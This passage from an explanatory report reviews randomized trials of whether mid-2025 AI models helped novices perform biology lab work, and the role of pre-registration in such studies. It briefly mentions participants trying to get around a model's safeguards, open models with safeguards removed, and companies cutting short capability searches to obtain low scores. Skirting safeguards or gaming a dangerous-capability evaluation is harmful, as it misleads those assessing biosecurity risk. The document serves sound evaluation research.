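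The clearest sign of uplift was in cell culture. Among everyone who entered the trial, 68.8 percent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without it (p = 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent (p = 0.025). Participants with AI also succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts.

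The figures for regular attenders need some caution because people who stay in a trial may differ from those who leave, and AI may have affected who stayed. This comparison therefore loses some of the protection of randomization. The researchers also tested four tasks as secondary outcomes and did not tighten the threshold for significance, reasoning that each task measures a separate skill. If AI made no difference to any of them, four independent tests would produce at least one significant result up to 19 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). The cell-culture result is good evidence that AI helped somewhat, but it is weaker than its p-value of 0.025 suggests.

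The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI arm was ahead at 21 of them, all but the final completion of molecular cloning. However, the steps are not independent. A person who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a few extra people who start the task can put their arm ahead at several steps in a row. The earliest step of each task was the participant's own report of having started. The 22 steps are therefore closer to four pieces of evidence, one per task, and even those four involve the same people.

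A statistical model of how far people got, which accounts for this order, gave a probability between 81 and 96 percent for each task that AI helped people advance. The researchers had also pre-registered one intermediate milestone per task. The AI arm did better on the milestones for cell culture, molecular cloning and RNA quantification, and the two arms were almost level on virus production, at about 13 percent each. None of these differences was significant. Most likely, AI helped people get started and move forward, but the last and hardest steps stopped most people in both arms.

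The researchers pooled the five tasks in a Bayesian model. The model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so data on one task can sharpen the estimate for another, and it allows for differences in skill between participants. For a "typical" task of this kind, it estimated a risk ratio of 1.42 (95 percent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The estimated probability that AI helps at all was 85.5 percent. For the core sequence, the risk ratio was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

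The researchers chose this analysis post hoc, after seeing that completion rates were too low for the planned tests to be very informative. They compared several versions of the model and got broadly similar pooled estimates, so the figure of 1.42 does not depend on one unusual modeling choice. The analysis still deserves less weight than a planned one. Its most useful result is probably the upper end of the interval, which makes it unlikely that mid-2025 AI systems tripled a novice's chances of completing a typical task.

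The trial also showed, contrary to some people's expectations, that some beginners could learn some bench work without a teacher. More than half of the internet arm succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Five people completed the whole core sequence with no AI and no teacher. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR, counts this baseline among the trial's main benefits because experts had disagreed about how much novices can do unaided. The researcher also reports that the lack of a significant effect surprised most experts and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat.

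Participants in the AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40 percent never uploaded an image, although images might have helped with failed experiments. Heavier users were not significantly more successful at cell culture. Both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and the eighth week, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the internet arm became more convinced that it would have helped. These are opinions, but they fit the view that novices could not easily turn the information available from the models into results, either because text is a poor way to teach hand skills or because they did not know how to use the models well.

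### Keeping the work harmless

The safety of a proxy task depends partly on its materials. Active Site's participants worked with human cells that had tested negative for human pathogens, a harmless laboratory strain of bacteria, and adeno-associated virus, which does not cause disease and cannot replicate on its own. The last task used genetic material unrelated to any virus.

The researchers also designed the tasks to be disconnected from one another, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes them as "chemically and biologically discontinuous". Someone who mastered every task would have practised the kinds of work needed to build a virus, but would not have made the parts of a dangerous one. An institutional review board, which protects people who take part in research, approved the trial, as did a biosafety committee, which examines the hazards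 of the biological work. Safety officers watched the sessions. Before the results came out, advisers considered the risks of publishing them.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that tasks should use harmless ingredients and also that no likely mistake should be able to create a hazard, because untrained people will make mistakes. A task fails their test if two of its materials are harmless separately but dangerous when mixed, even if the instructions never call for mixing them. They also advise observing participants at all times and seeking formal review even when the law doesn't require it.

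Even when the materials are harmless, a trial can teach its participants skills an attacker would need, and they learn more of those skills the closer the tasks come to them. This hazard was small in Active Site's trial because the tasks taught general techniques used in many branches of biology. It would be larger in a trial of trained scientists working on new designs, so METR warns in its account of the Active Site trial that such research will need closer oversight.

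### From a harmless task to a weapon

The trial uses adeno-associated virus as a harmless stand-in, and it matters because its result may carry over to dangerous work. That inference is uncertain because the two kinds of work differ in several ways.

Some of the differences mainly affect the success rate in both arms, and others affect the gap between the arms. An easier task can overstate how many novices would succeed at the real one without exaggerating how much AI helps. An uplift trial measures the gap, so researchers need to examine how each difference affects it.

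Active Site gave participants a working laboratory with the materials supplied, whereas an attacker would first have to set one up and obtain everything in it. This makes novices look more capable than they would be on their own. Skipping these stages could hide uplift if AI is good at helping people plan and equip a laboratory. It could also exaggerate the importance of uplift if nearly everyone would fail to obtain what they need, with or without AI.

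The researchers made molecular cloning easier than it usually is, and the harmless virus is simpler to produce than some viruses that cause disease. Participants also didn't have to combine the tasks into one continuous project, so the trial could not have detected whether AI is especially helpful or especially unreliable for coordinating a long project. The estimate of 1.42 is for a single typical task, not a complete project.

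Participants were paid volunteers who earned an hourly wage and a completion bonus. They attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, so they were motivated, but someone planning an attack might persist for years. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that payment can imitate an attacker's motivation but can also attract people who care mostly about the money. An eight-week trial underestimates uplift if persistence lets people correct an AI system's mistakes, but overestimates it if persistence lets people without AI catch up.

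Participants in both arms were novices working alone, with no knowledgeable friend to ask. That suits the scenario of an isolated attacker, but it may inflate the apparent benefit of AI, which can take the friend's place. The trial also doesn't cover groups with some training, or the case that *From Protocol to Pipette* calls relatively unexplored, in which a novice leaves the bench work to others.

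Participants had a lawful task, so they could search openly and ask an AI system anything they liked about it, whereas an attacker would have to hide the purpose of the work from suppliers and AI companies. Active Site's models ran without classifiers, so the trial may overstate the help available from a well-guarded commercial model. Its conditions are closer to those of an attacker using an open model with its safeguards removed.

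These differences do not all bias the result in the same direction, so adding a fixed margin would not correct it. Active Site's researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, and against concluding that their participants could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project unaided. An expert interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) noted that researchers have to restrict the routes to an attack to run a study, so finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others.

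A positive result would face the same objections. If AI had doubled the completion rate for the core sequence, skeptics could have replied that the difficulty of acquiring materials and working in secret would still stop an attacker. The trial is most useful for answering the narrower question of whether access to AI makes a beginner better at bench work. Both sides need that answer, and harmless cells are a close proxy here because handling them takes many of the same skills as handling dangerous ones.

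### Choosing a task that can show uplift

The Los Alamos pilot was much smaller than Active Site's trial. Ten employees with no laboratory experience spent about three days on a common procedure in which ordinary laboratory bacteria make a harmless protein. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used the internet alone. On the first attempt, three people finished with AI and one without. After a second attempt, four people had finished with AI and three without. A chemical test confirmed that three people in the AI group and two in the other had produced the protein.

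With five people in each arm, such differences could easily arise by chance, and Romero-Severson and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, for instance by suggesting another question to put to the model. This kept participants moving but makes the arms harder to compare, because the results depend partly on the experts. A helper standing next to a participant can also hardly avoid knowing which arm that person is in.

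The pilot's main product was advice on how to choose a task. The team gives five criteria, in order of importance:

1. **Safe.** The task involves no hazardous material, and no likely mistake can create any.
2. **Resolving.** Very few people without AI, or none, can complete it.
3. **Representative.** It resembles something a person would do under a reasonable account of the threat, with the equipment that person would have.
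4. **Segmented.** It divides into parts that people can attempt even if they failed an earlier part.
5. **Objective.** The outcome depends as little as possible on an observer's judgment. A measured quantity is better than a note that the yield was "high".

Active Site's trial satisfies most of these criteria. It used harmless materials, instruments measured the outcomes, and few people in the internet arm completed the core sequence. It was only partly segmented, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production. The researchers acknowledge that this makes it harder to isolate AI's effect on a single task.

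The second criterion is that people without AI tend to fail at the task. Romero-Severson and colleagues include it because a trial cannot detect uplift if there is no room for improvement, though it can look like a way of arranging for AI to win. If 90 percent of the internet arm succeeds, the AI arm's success rate can be at most 1.11 times as high, whereas if 5 percent succeeds, it can be up to 20 times as high. The team's own task turned out to be too easy by this standard.

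The criterion does not guarantee a finding of uplift. If nobody can complete a task without AI and the AI system is useless, nobody will complete it with AI either, and the trial will correctly find no uplift. Active Site's core sequence nearly met the criterion, and the result was not statistically significant. When people almost never complete a task unaided, several successes in the AI arm could produce a large likelihood ratio in favor of uplift, because they would be very improbable if AI made no difference.

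The design of a trial and the interpretation of its results can still favor the conclusion that AI increases risk. If nobody in the internet arm can succeed, the AI arm cannot do worse, so the trial cannot show that AI misleads people. Active Site could observe that the AI arm did slightly worse at cloning only because some people in the internet arm succeeded. When designers pick a task because it is too hard to do with the internet alone, uplift on that task is not typical of uplift across a weapons project, where many steps may be easy to look up. A headline that omits how the task was chosen would exaggerate the danger.

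A task can also be too hard even for people with AI, as Active Site's core sequence largely was. Ideally, people would fail a task without AI and might pass it with AI, but designers can't be sure they have found such a task unless they already know how much AI helps. They can avoid guessing by including a range of tasks, some of them easier. In Active Site's trial, cell culture was informative because about half of the internet arm succeeded, which left room for AI to help or hinder.

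Romero-Severson and colleagues' next piece of advice is harder to defend. They recommend taking a task that fits the threat and adding constraints, such as limited time, incomplete supplies or mislabelled samples, to create a barrier that people without AI would find hard to diagnose. They say that finding a naturally occurring task that is both realistic and hard enough would take "an immense investment", because the team would have to test one candidate after another on volunteers.

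This advice is flawed because it defines a good obstacle by what people cannot do without AI. A designer who knows that chatbots are good at working out why a procedure failed could plant a fault that only careful reasoning will uncover. The AI arm would probably do better, and the size of its advantage would mostly reflect the choice of fault. A designer who wanted a reassuring result could instead plant a fault such as a worn instrument that works only for someone with a practised hand. Both trials could be perfectly randomized and honestly reported.

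The obstacles may be realistic. The same paper describes a hypothetical attacker with few resources who has to make do with limited and unsuitable supplies, and an incomplete kit is part of that scenario. The way the designers select the obstacles matters. They could take them from records of what commonly goes wrong for beginners, perhaps the notebooks from Active Site's internet arm, and fix the list before trying any of them on an AI system. Obstacles chosen this way would favour AI only as much as real difficulties do.

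Romero-Severson and colleagues might reply to this worry that they see an uplift study mainly as a way to learn how people and AI systems work together, rather than as a verdict. They want researchers to record the number and type of mistakes at each stage, and they consider observations of participants as important as the numbers. A planted fault is useful for that purpose because it shows how people respond when something goes wrong, but it introduces bias when someone quotes the resulting success rates as a measure of danger.

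### Cost, speed and leaks between the arms

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, according to the account for METR. It occupied four people for more than a year. Money is the lesser problem, according to that account, since one leading biology benchmark cost an estimated $0.4 million and another $2.9 million. Skilled staff are harder to find, particularly people who can run a laboratory full of beginners. Once a team has recruited participants, letting them use one more AI model adds little to the cost, but measuring that model separately would require another arm and more people.

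Speed is a more serious limit, because AI companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial. The AI arm received GPT-5 for the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five days. Everyone in the arm got the new models at the same time, so the comparison between the arms is still fair, but the result is an average over a changing set of models.

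METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that companies can repeat for every model. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly want a few large trials to identify where uplift occurs, so that researchers can turn those points into tests for any new model. Either plan is more realistic than a trial for every release. But as METR acknowledges, it works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, or if the risk in the meantime is tolerable. A company that has published a model's weights cannot take them back. METR also urges companies to build safeguards before a trial shows the need for them, because safeguards take months to develop.

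People in the internet arm may break the rules and use AI. In Active Site's exit survey, four of the 76 people in that arm admitted to occasionally using it for help with the study, in at most a quarter of sessions. Excluding them did not change any conclusion. The true number may be higher, since some people may not have admitted to breaking the rules.

Paskov and colleagues heard about this problem and many others when they interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running uplift studies. They held the interviews in July and August 2025, while Active Site's participants were still in the laboratory. The practitioners' 16 studies covered several fields, and six were in biology, more than in any other field. Three of the studies were never going to be published, for commercial or security reasons. Two of the ten people who wrote up the interviews also wrote the report on Active Site's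 trial, so the two sources are not fully independent.

One practitioner expected cheating to be much more common than in a drug trial, where people who don't receive the drug usually can't get it elsewhere. Suggested remedies include restricted computers, separate rooms, and an amnesty at the end that lets participants admit to using AI without losing their pay. Active Site used restricted computers and separate rooms, and its exit survey partly served the purpose of an amnesty.

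Users' skill also complicates these trials. A practitioner at an AI company thought that someone who had never used AI would show little uplift but might do much better after six months of practice. Active Site's four-hour course brought participants to a similar level, but it did not make anyone an expert user. A trial therefore measures a model together with its users, and the result can become outdated as users gain skill, even if the model stays the same.

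The comparison arm is changing too. Active Site had to block AI summaries to create an internet without AI, which fewer people now use. A trial measures the total effect of AI if its comparison arm has no AI, but only what a new model adds if that arm includes today's common AI tools. Paskov and colleagues report one expert's fear of a "boiling frog" problem, in which each new model looks only slightly more helpful than the last while the total effect grows large. Researchers can avoid this by keeping an arm without AI in every trial, even though it becomes less realistic each year.

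Practitioners also worried about models that change without notice. One found that a model refused more requests after an update and that the earlier version was no longer available. Companies could solve this by guaranteeing researchers a fixed version for the length of a study. This would make results easier to interpret, but in a trial lasting months, the model would be old by the time the results came out.

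### A snapshot of mid-2025

Active Site calls its result a snapshot, and by December 2026 it is well out of date. The newest models in the trial have several successors, and Rodriguez and colleagues expect that trials with 2026 models could find greater uplift. The null result is therefore weak evidence about current systems. The internet arm's results should stay useful for longer, because they show what novices could do in eight weeks without AI, and later trials can use them as a baseline.

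Active Site appears to be repeating the trial. The mentor for its research fellowship, described in MATS's *Active Site*, expects data from "a new 2026 novice uplift study", including chat logs and weekly notebooks. Active Site had released no results from the study by early December 2026. If the new trial keeps the same tasks and a similar pool of participants, comparing its results with those from 2025 could show whether better models have changed what novices achieve. However, the two groups would be different people tested in different years, and people's experience with AI has grown in the meantime, so the randomized comparison within the new trial would be stronger evidence.

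Trials of trained biologists are further off. Active Site has said its method could extend to PhD students, but no hands-on trial of similar size had tested experts by the same date. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when the task is to create something new rather than follow an established procedure.

AI companies have begun to use simulated laboratories. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which the outside group Sequitur Research asked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to carry out simulated genetic work on three harmless organisms, which served as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Researchers can rerun the test on each new model. But the model works alone and nobody handles a sample, so a high score would not show that a person could use its advice to do the work by hand. The test is more relevant to a future in which AI systems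 control automated laboratories and users need little skill.

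## Pre-registering hypotheses, outcomes and analysis

Even in a randomized trial that measures its outcomes with instruments, researchers can decide after the data arrive which task matters most, whom to exclude, which statistical test to run and how good a sample must be to count as a success. With pre-registration, they make these decisions before anyone knows which choice would favour which conclusion.

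Suppose an AI system makes no difference, and researchers compare the two arms on ten outcomes, each at the usual threshold of 0.05. Each test has a 95 percent chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten find nothing is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, which leaves a 40 percent chance of at least one false positive. For *k* tests the formula is:

*chance of at least one false positive = 1 − 0.95^k*

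When there is no real effect, five independent tests at the 5 percent significance threshold have a 23 percent chance of producing at least one false positive, and twenty have a 64 percent chance. Outcomes from the same participants are usually correlated, which lowers these figures somewhat. Even with a single outcome, if researchers test after each additional 20 percent of participants and stop as soon as the difference is significant, the false-positive rate rises from 5 percent to about 14 percent.

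This can happen without dishonesty, because a researcher who sees the AI arm ahead on one task may sincerely come to believe that this task was always the important one. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, calls this postdiction, which means forming or improving a hypothesis to fit results already seen. Registering a primary outcome limits this problem because the main conclusion then rests on one test, with its 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Researchers can still run the other nine tests, but readers will know that none of them was the planned main test.

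The temptation is greater when the subjects are AI models, because another run costs almost nothing. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points to the number of possible combinations of prompt, model, randomness setting and method of reading the answers. Six prompts, four models, three settings and two methods make 144 versions of one experiment. Tests for dangerous abilities are a partial exception, because testers try many prompts in order to find a model's best performance. But a company that wants a low score can stop trying early, so the plan for such a test should fix how much effort goes into the search.

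Advance plans come in three forms. A *registration* is a short, time-stamped record of the hypothesis, the primary outcome and the main test. A *statistical analysis plan* is longer and specifies details such as how to count people who drop out. In a *registered report*, a journal's reviewers judge the question and methods before the data exist. If they approve, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results. This removes much of the reason for researchers to abandon a study with an unwelcome result, which a registration alone does not prevent.

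### OpenAI's study of 2024

An early study of AI and biological risk led to a public dispute that a registered primary outcome could largely have prevented. For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The experts received a research version that answered dangerous questions. The students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards.

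Participants attempted five written research tasks, one for each stage of a biological attack from the first idea to release. The contractor Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and based each on a different agent and process, so that no participant's answers would form a usable plan. Participants worked under supervision for up to five hours, and the median time was about three. Experts scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which came from the AI arm. OpenAI also recorded the time taken and how difficult participants found each task.

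Average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points, though OpenAI noted that people using a chatbot may write down more of what they find. Innovation scores were low in every group, and GPT-4 made no clear difference to time or difficulty. OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 for accuracy, a level it treated as concerning. More people reached that level with GPT-4 on almost every task, but the differences were not statistically significant.

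OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and that the effect was not large enough to be conclusive. But it also wrote in its discussion that the research version might increase experts' access to information about biological threats.

### The dispute over the correction

The finding of no significant difference depended on a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.005, and the chance of at least one false positive drops from 40 percent to about 5 percent. OpenAI compared the arms on all five measures, for all five tasks, in both groups, which makes 50 comparisons. Correcting for all of them would set the threshold at 0.001.

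This protection makes real effects easier to miss. Suppose GPT-4 truly raised scores by half a standard deviation, conventionally called a medium effect. With 25 people in each arm, a one-sided test would detect that effect a little more than half the time at a threshold of 0.05, but less than one time in ten at 0.001.

OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only that measure and had not corrected for multiple comparisons. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, objected that total accuracy was the obvious thing to test. He argued that the correction is meant for researchers who try many unrelated comparisons without a clear hypothesis, whereas this study had a clear hypothesis that a language model makes people more accurate. He thought OpenAI had probably made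 an innocent mistake, but one that understated the risk. He also complained that the company had not reported the p-value or the test behind the footnote.

Marcus has the better argument about which test to use. Correcting for multiple comparisons across individual tasks is useful for finding out which tasks GPT-4 helps with. But the study's headline was about whether GPT-4 helps overall, and a single test of total accuracy is a more direct way to assess that.

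Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He noted that on each of the five tasks, more experts reached the high score with GPT-4 than without it, and compared this to five coin tosses all coming up tails, which has a probability of 1 in 32. But the same 50 people did all five tasks, so the results are not independent. If random assignment happened to put stronger experts in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to lead on every task. Marcus also pointed out that on one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the high score, compared with one of the 25 without it. A split at least this favourable to GPT-4 would occur by chance about 17 percent of the time. He also picked that task after seeing the results for all five, and corrections for multiple comparisons are meant to guard against this kind of selection.

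Walsh, summarising the dispute for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote that the results would have been significant without the correction. OpenAI's footnote supports this for total accuracy, but not for each of the 50 comparisons.

OpenAI's report mentions no registration, so readers cannot tell whether the company had always planned to judge GPT-4 task by task. They also cannot rule out that critics prefer total accuracy partly because that result was significant. If OpenAI had named total accuracy as its primary outcome beforehand, its main conclusion would have needed no correction for multiple comparisons, and the press would probably have reported a significant uplift. If it had registered the task-by-task analysis, critics could have objected to the plan before anyone knew which side it favoured. Marcus asked for a follow-up with more experts and "a single preregistered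 test with no Bonferroni correction".

Here the cautious choice by ordinary statistical standards made a product look safer, whereas people usually discuss flexible analysis as a way of producing exciting findings. OpenAI acknowledged in the same report that standard methods guard against false positives, although a false negative may do much more harm when the question is whether a model is dangerous.

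Researchers still disagree about how strict the tests for statistical significance should be in these studies. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues for lenient corrections for multiple comparisons, because strict ones can hide real risks, and recommends that researchers publish both the raw and the corrected p-values. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects. Either policy is defensible if researchers adopt it before they see the data. Publishing both p-values takes little extra work and would have made OpenAI's result much easier to judge.

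### Active Site's registration, step by step

Active Site's researchers publicly registered their laboratory trial of 153 novices before participants began, using AsPredicted, a website that time-stamps such records. They specified success at all three core tasks as the primary outcome, and a one-sided test. They also reported their departures from the registration.

The registration also specified how participants would be randomly assigned to study arms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes random numbers at set times, and the registration named in advance the times whose numbers would be used. An independent statistician ran the draw. These steps prevented anyone from repeating the draw until the stronger participants landed in a preferred arm.

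The researchers registered a separate statistical analysis plan after the trial had started but before unblinding, which is when analysts learn who was in which arm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* discloses four main changes:

| Change | When | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| An easier micropipetting standard let people move on to later tasks | Second day | Few people were passing |
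| The DNA yield required for the cloning milestone fell to a fifth | Before anyone submitted a sample | The capacity of the purification kit |
| Fisher's exact test replaced a z-test | After the start, before unblinding | Too few successes for a z-test |
| The virus yield required for success fell to a fifth | After the trial ended, before unblinding | Participants had received little starting material |

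The first two changes look harmless because they came early, applied to both arms and removed obstacles that had little to do with AI. Without the easier micropipetting standard, many participants would have lost up to ten days before they could attempt the tasks that counted.

Switching from a z-test to Fisher's exact test was right for the primary outcome. A z-test relies on an approximation that works poorly when very few people succeed, and only nine people completed the core sequence. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by considering every possible split of those nine successes between the arms. It gave a p-value of 0.759. A z-test on the same counts gives about 0.64, so the conclusion would have been the same.

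The change made more difference for cell culture, where 53 of the 77 people with AI succeeded, against 42 of the 76 without it. Fisher's test gives 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, while a plain z-test on the same counts gives about 0.042. The z-test's approximation is adequate with 95 successes, so the reason for the change did not apply to this task. Under the original test, the paper could have reported a significant gain in cell culture among all participants. But a common variant of the z-test that adjusts for small samples also gives 0.059, so conclusions should depend little on which side of 0.05 the result falls.

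Researchers who know which arm each participant was in can pick the test that gives the result they want. Active Site's analysts did not know this when they changed the test, so they could not have chosen the new one for its effect on the cell culture result.

The lower threshold for virus yield deserves the most scrutiny, because virus production is part of the primary outcome and the researchers lowered the threshold after all the work was over. They set it to match what their own staff achieved, which is sensible because a threshold that trained staff could not reach would mainly have tested the supply of materials. Analysts who don't know which arm is which also cannot lower a threshold to favor one of them.

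The new bar can still change the result, even if no one intends it to. If AI helps people produce a little virus but not a lot, a low bar will reveal uplift that a high one would miss. A high bar will be better at revealing uplift if AI mostly helps people refine a method that already works. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore advises researchers who change a measure during a study to report the results under both versions.

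### What the one-sided test could not show

The registration specified a one-sided test, which checks only whether the AI arm did better. This makes uplift easier to detect with a given number of participants, and it suits a study of misuse, where the worry is that AI helps. Registering the choice matters because a researcher who switches to a one-sided test after seeing which arm is ahead halves the p-value. Among regular attenders, for example, the cell-culture result had a one-sided p-value of 0.025. A two-sided test, which also allows for the possibility that AI makes participants perform worse, would give about 0.05.

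The drawback is that the test could not have shown that AI held people back. If nobody in the AI arm had finished the core sequence and 20 people in the internet arm had, the p-value would have been 1, and the formal conclusion would still have been "no significant uplift". AI could plausibly have held people back, because the models often gave participants wrong sequences and materials for molecular cloning, the one task on which the AI arm did slightly worse. This limitation may not matter to a policymaker deciding whether to restrict a model, but it matters to anyone studying how novices and chatbots work together, who also needs to know whether chatbots hinder novices.

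### Telling the planned result from the later ones

The trial's paper reports a null result for the primary outcome and an estimate that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Readers could easily confuse the two findings, but the registration shows that the researchers had committed to the primary outcome analysis. The 1.4 estimate comes from a pooled analysis they added later, and they label it post hoc in the abstract.

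The estimate could still be right despite that label, but the researchers could have pooled the data in other ways, or not at all, and readers can't know what they would have done if the first results had looked different. The estimate is best treated as a hypothesis for the next trial, which could register it as the primary outcome.

Without the label, the modest benefit might have become the main finding. Active Site's plain-language summary states the null result and then describes "a positive trend", with the AI arm ahead at 16 of 17 steps. In the paper, it is ahead at 21 of 22. Both counts favor the AI arm, but the number of steps depends on how someone divides the work, and neither count is the primary outcome. The paper's discussion section also states that access to AI improved cell culture. The registered comparison of cell culture success rates fell just short of significance, and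 the firmer evidence is how quickly people succeeded, which the analysis plan listed as exploratory.

The plan also makes the subgroup results easier to trust. The researchers had listed most of the subgroup comparisons in advance, including those by reasoning score, biology experience and previous use of chatbots, and found no group that AI clearly helped more than others. They could probably have found one if they had been free to choose subgroups after seeing the data.

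### What registration has done in other fields

There are too few uplift studies to show whether registration makes them more reliable, so the evidence comes from medicine and psychology. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Only 2 of the 25 later trials (8 percent) did, and these 25 were published after researchers began declaring their outcomes in a public registry.

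The drop may also have other causes. Ordinary care for heart patients improved around 2000, which leaves a new drug less to add, and researchers may already have found the most effective treatments. Kaplan and Irvin checked two other explanations, placebo use and industry funding, and neither accounted for the drop. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome, which supports registration as part of the cause. Researchers free to choose their main measure afterwards could have presented many of those trials as successes.

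In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the registered reports. Many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, perhaps because someone doubted them, but the figure was only 50 percent among the 30 that tested something new. Registered reports have guaranteed publication as well as a fixed plan, so the gap doesn't show what registration achieves alone. Psychologists may also choose the registered format for riskier hypotheses.

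In both fields, researchers mostly had reason to want a positive result, and registration was associated with fewer positive results. Researchers studying AI and biology face pressure both to find uplift and to find none, so registration need not lower the share of studies that find it. In OpenAI's case, registration might have raised that share.

Claims that a study was pre-registered also need checking. In 2023 Protzko and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Four laboratories had replicated one another's new findings at a high rate, which the researchers credited to careful practices, including pre-registration. The journal retracted the paper in 2024. According to the retraction notice, the researchers had not registered the measures and analyses behind the title's claim, although they had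 said they did. They accepted that these statements were incorrect for the project as a whole but disputed the journal's other concerns. Several of them were prominent advocates of pre-registration and knew what it required. Critics found the mistake by comparing the paper with the project's records, which they could do only because the records were open.

### What a plan cannot fix

Pre-registration commits researchers to a design but does not improve it. Suppose the 2023 MIT classroom exercise had been registered with the prediction that groups of students would get relevant information from chatbots within an hour. The prediction would have come true and the researchers would have followed their plan exactly, but the exercise would still have had no group without chatbots. Likewise, a researcher who wants a reassuring result could register a task that nobody can finish and then truthfully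 report no significant difference. Registration removes choices made after the data arrive, but it does not correct a scenario, task or comparison arm that builds in the expected result, and it may make such a design look more credible.

The second difficulty is time. *Reproducibility* cites survey evidence that researchers who pre-register recommend it but also report more stress and longer projects. An AI company with only a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it may not have that time. It could instead register one standing plan, with the same tasks, study arms and tests for each new model, then file only changes to it. This would also expose any change that coincided with a worrying model.

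In longer trials the AI system may also change partway through, a problem that practitioners described to Paskov and colleagues. A plan can set a rule for models that don't exist yet, such as giving every new release to the whole AI arm on the same day.

The third problem is specific to dangerous subjects. A useful plan describes the tasks and the scoring, and in a study of weapons planning those details could show an attacker which steps experts consider critical. OpenAI withheld its task list and scoring guide for this reason. Active Site could publish its plan because its tasks were harmless, which is a further advantage of benign proxies.

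### Sealed registration

Researchers can commit to a plan without publishing it by giving it to a trusted custodian. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart run a secure track for uplift studies. The institutes would keep the plans in restricted-access repositories and arrange an independent review of the methods before data collection begins. That review is the most valuable part of the proposal because a reviewer could notice a missing control group while there was still time to add one. But both sides would need to trust the custodian, and critics of a government's AI policy may not trust that government's institute.

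A team can use a *cryptographic hash* to prove, without a custodian, that its plan has not changed. A hash function is a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters, called its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, a tiny edit gives a completely different one, and nobody can work out the text from the fingerprint. The team publishes the plan's fingerprint with a date. After the trial, it shows the plan to a reader, who computes the fingerprint again and checks that it matches the published one.

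Registries already use the technique. An entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2025), where economists register randomized trials, displays two fingerprints for an uploaded plan, made with the functions MD5 and SHA-1. These functions can detect accidental changes to a file the registry holds, but they are too weak for a sealed plan because cryptographers have shown how to make two different files with the same fingerprint. A dishonest team could prepare two such plans and later reveal whichever suited the result. Newer functions such as SHA-256 have no known weakness of this kind.

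Even with a strong hash, an outsider can guess the wording of a short, predictable plan and test each guess against the fingerprint, so the team should add a long random string to the file before sealing it. A team could also seal ten plans with ten different primary outcomes and open only the one whose prediction succeeded. If AI made no difference, the team would still have about a 40 percent chance of a "confirmed" prediction, the same as if it had run ten tests openly. To prevent this, a registry has to record how many plans each team has sealed for a study.

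The larger drawback is that outsiders can't criticize the plan. A fingerprint proves that a plan existed on a certain date, but it doesn't show whether the plan was good. Marcus could challenge OpenAI's correction because the company had described it publicly. If a team never reveals its plan because the tasks are too sensitive, outsiders can't even check that the team followed it.

However, most of what critics need would be safe to publish. A team could publish the number of participants, the study arms, the primary outcome in general terms, the statistical test and the rules for exclusions, and seal only the tasks and the scoring guide. OpenAI could have registered "one test of total accuracy across five tasks" without revealing anything dangerous.

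### Four levels of transparency

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 guidelines for trials like these. One asks researchers to register before they begin, keep a public history of versions, and record and justify departures as they happen. The guidelines also grade transparency on four levels, and a study should make stronger causal claims only as it meets more of them:

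1. **Disclosure.** Researchers report whether they registered the study, shared the data and so on, and how.
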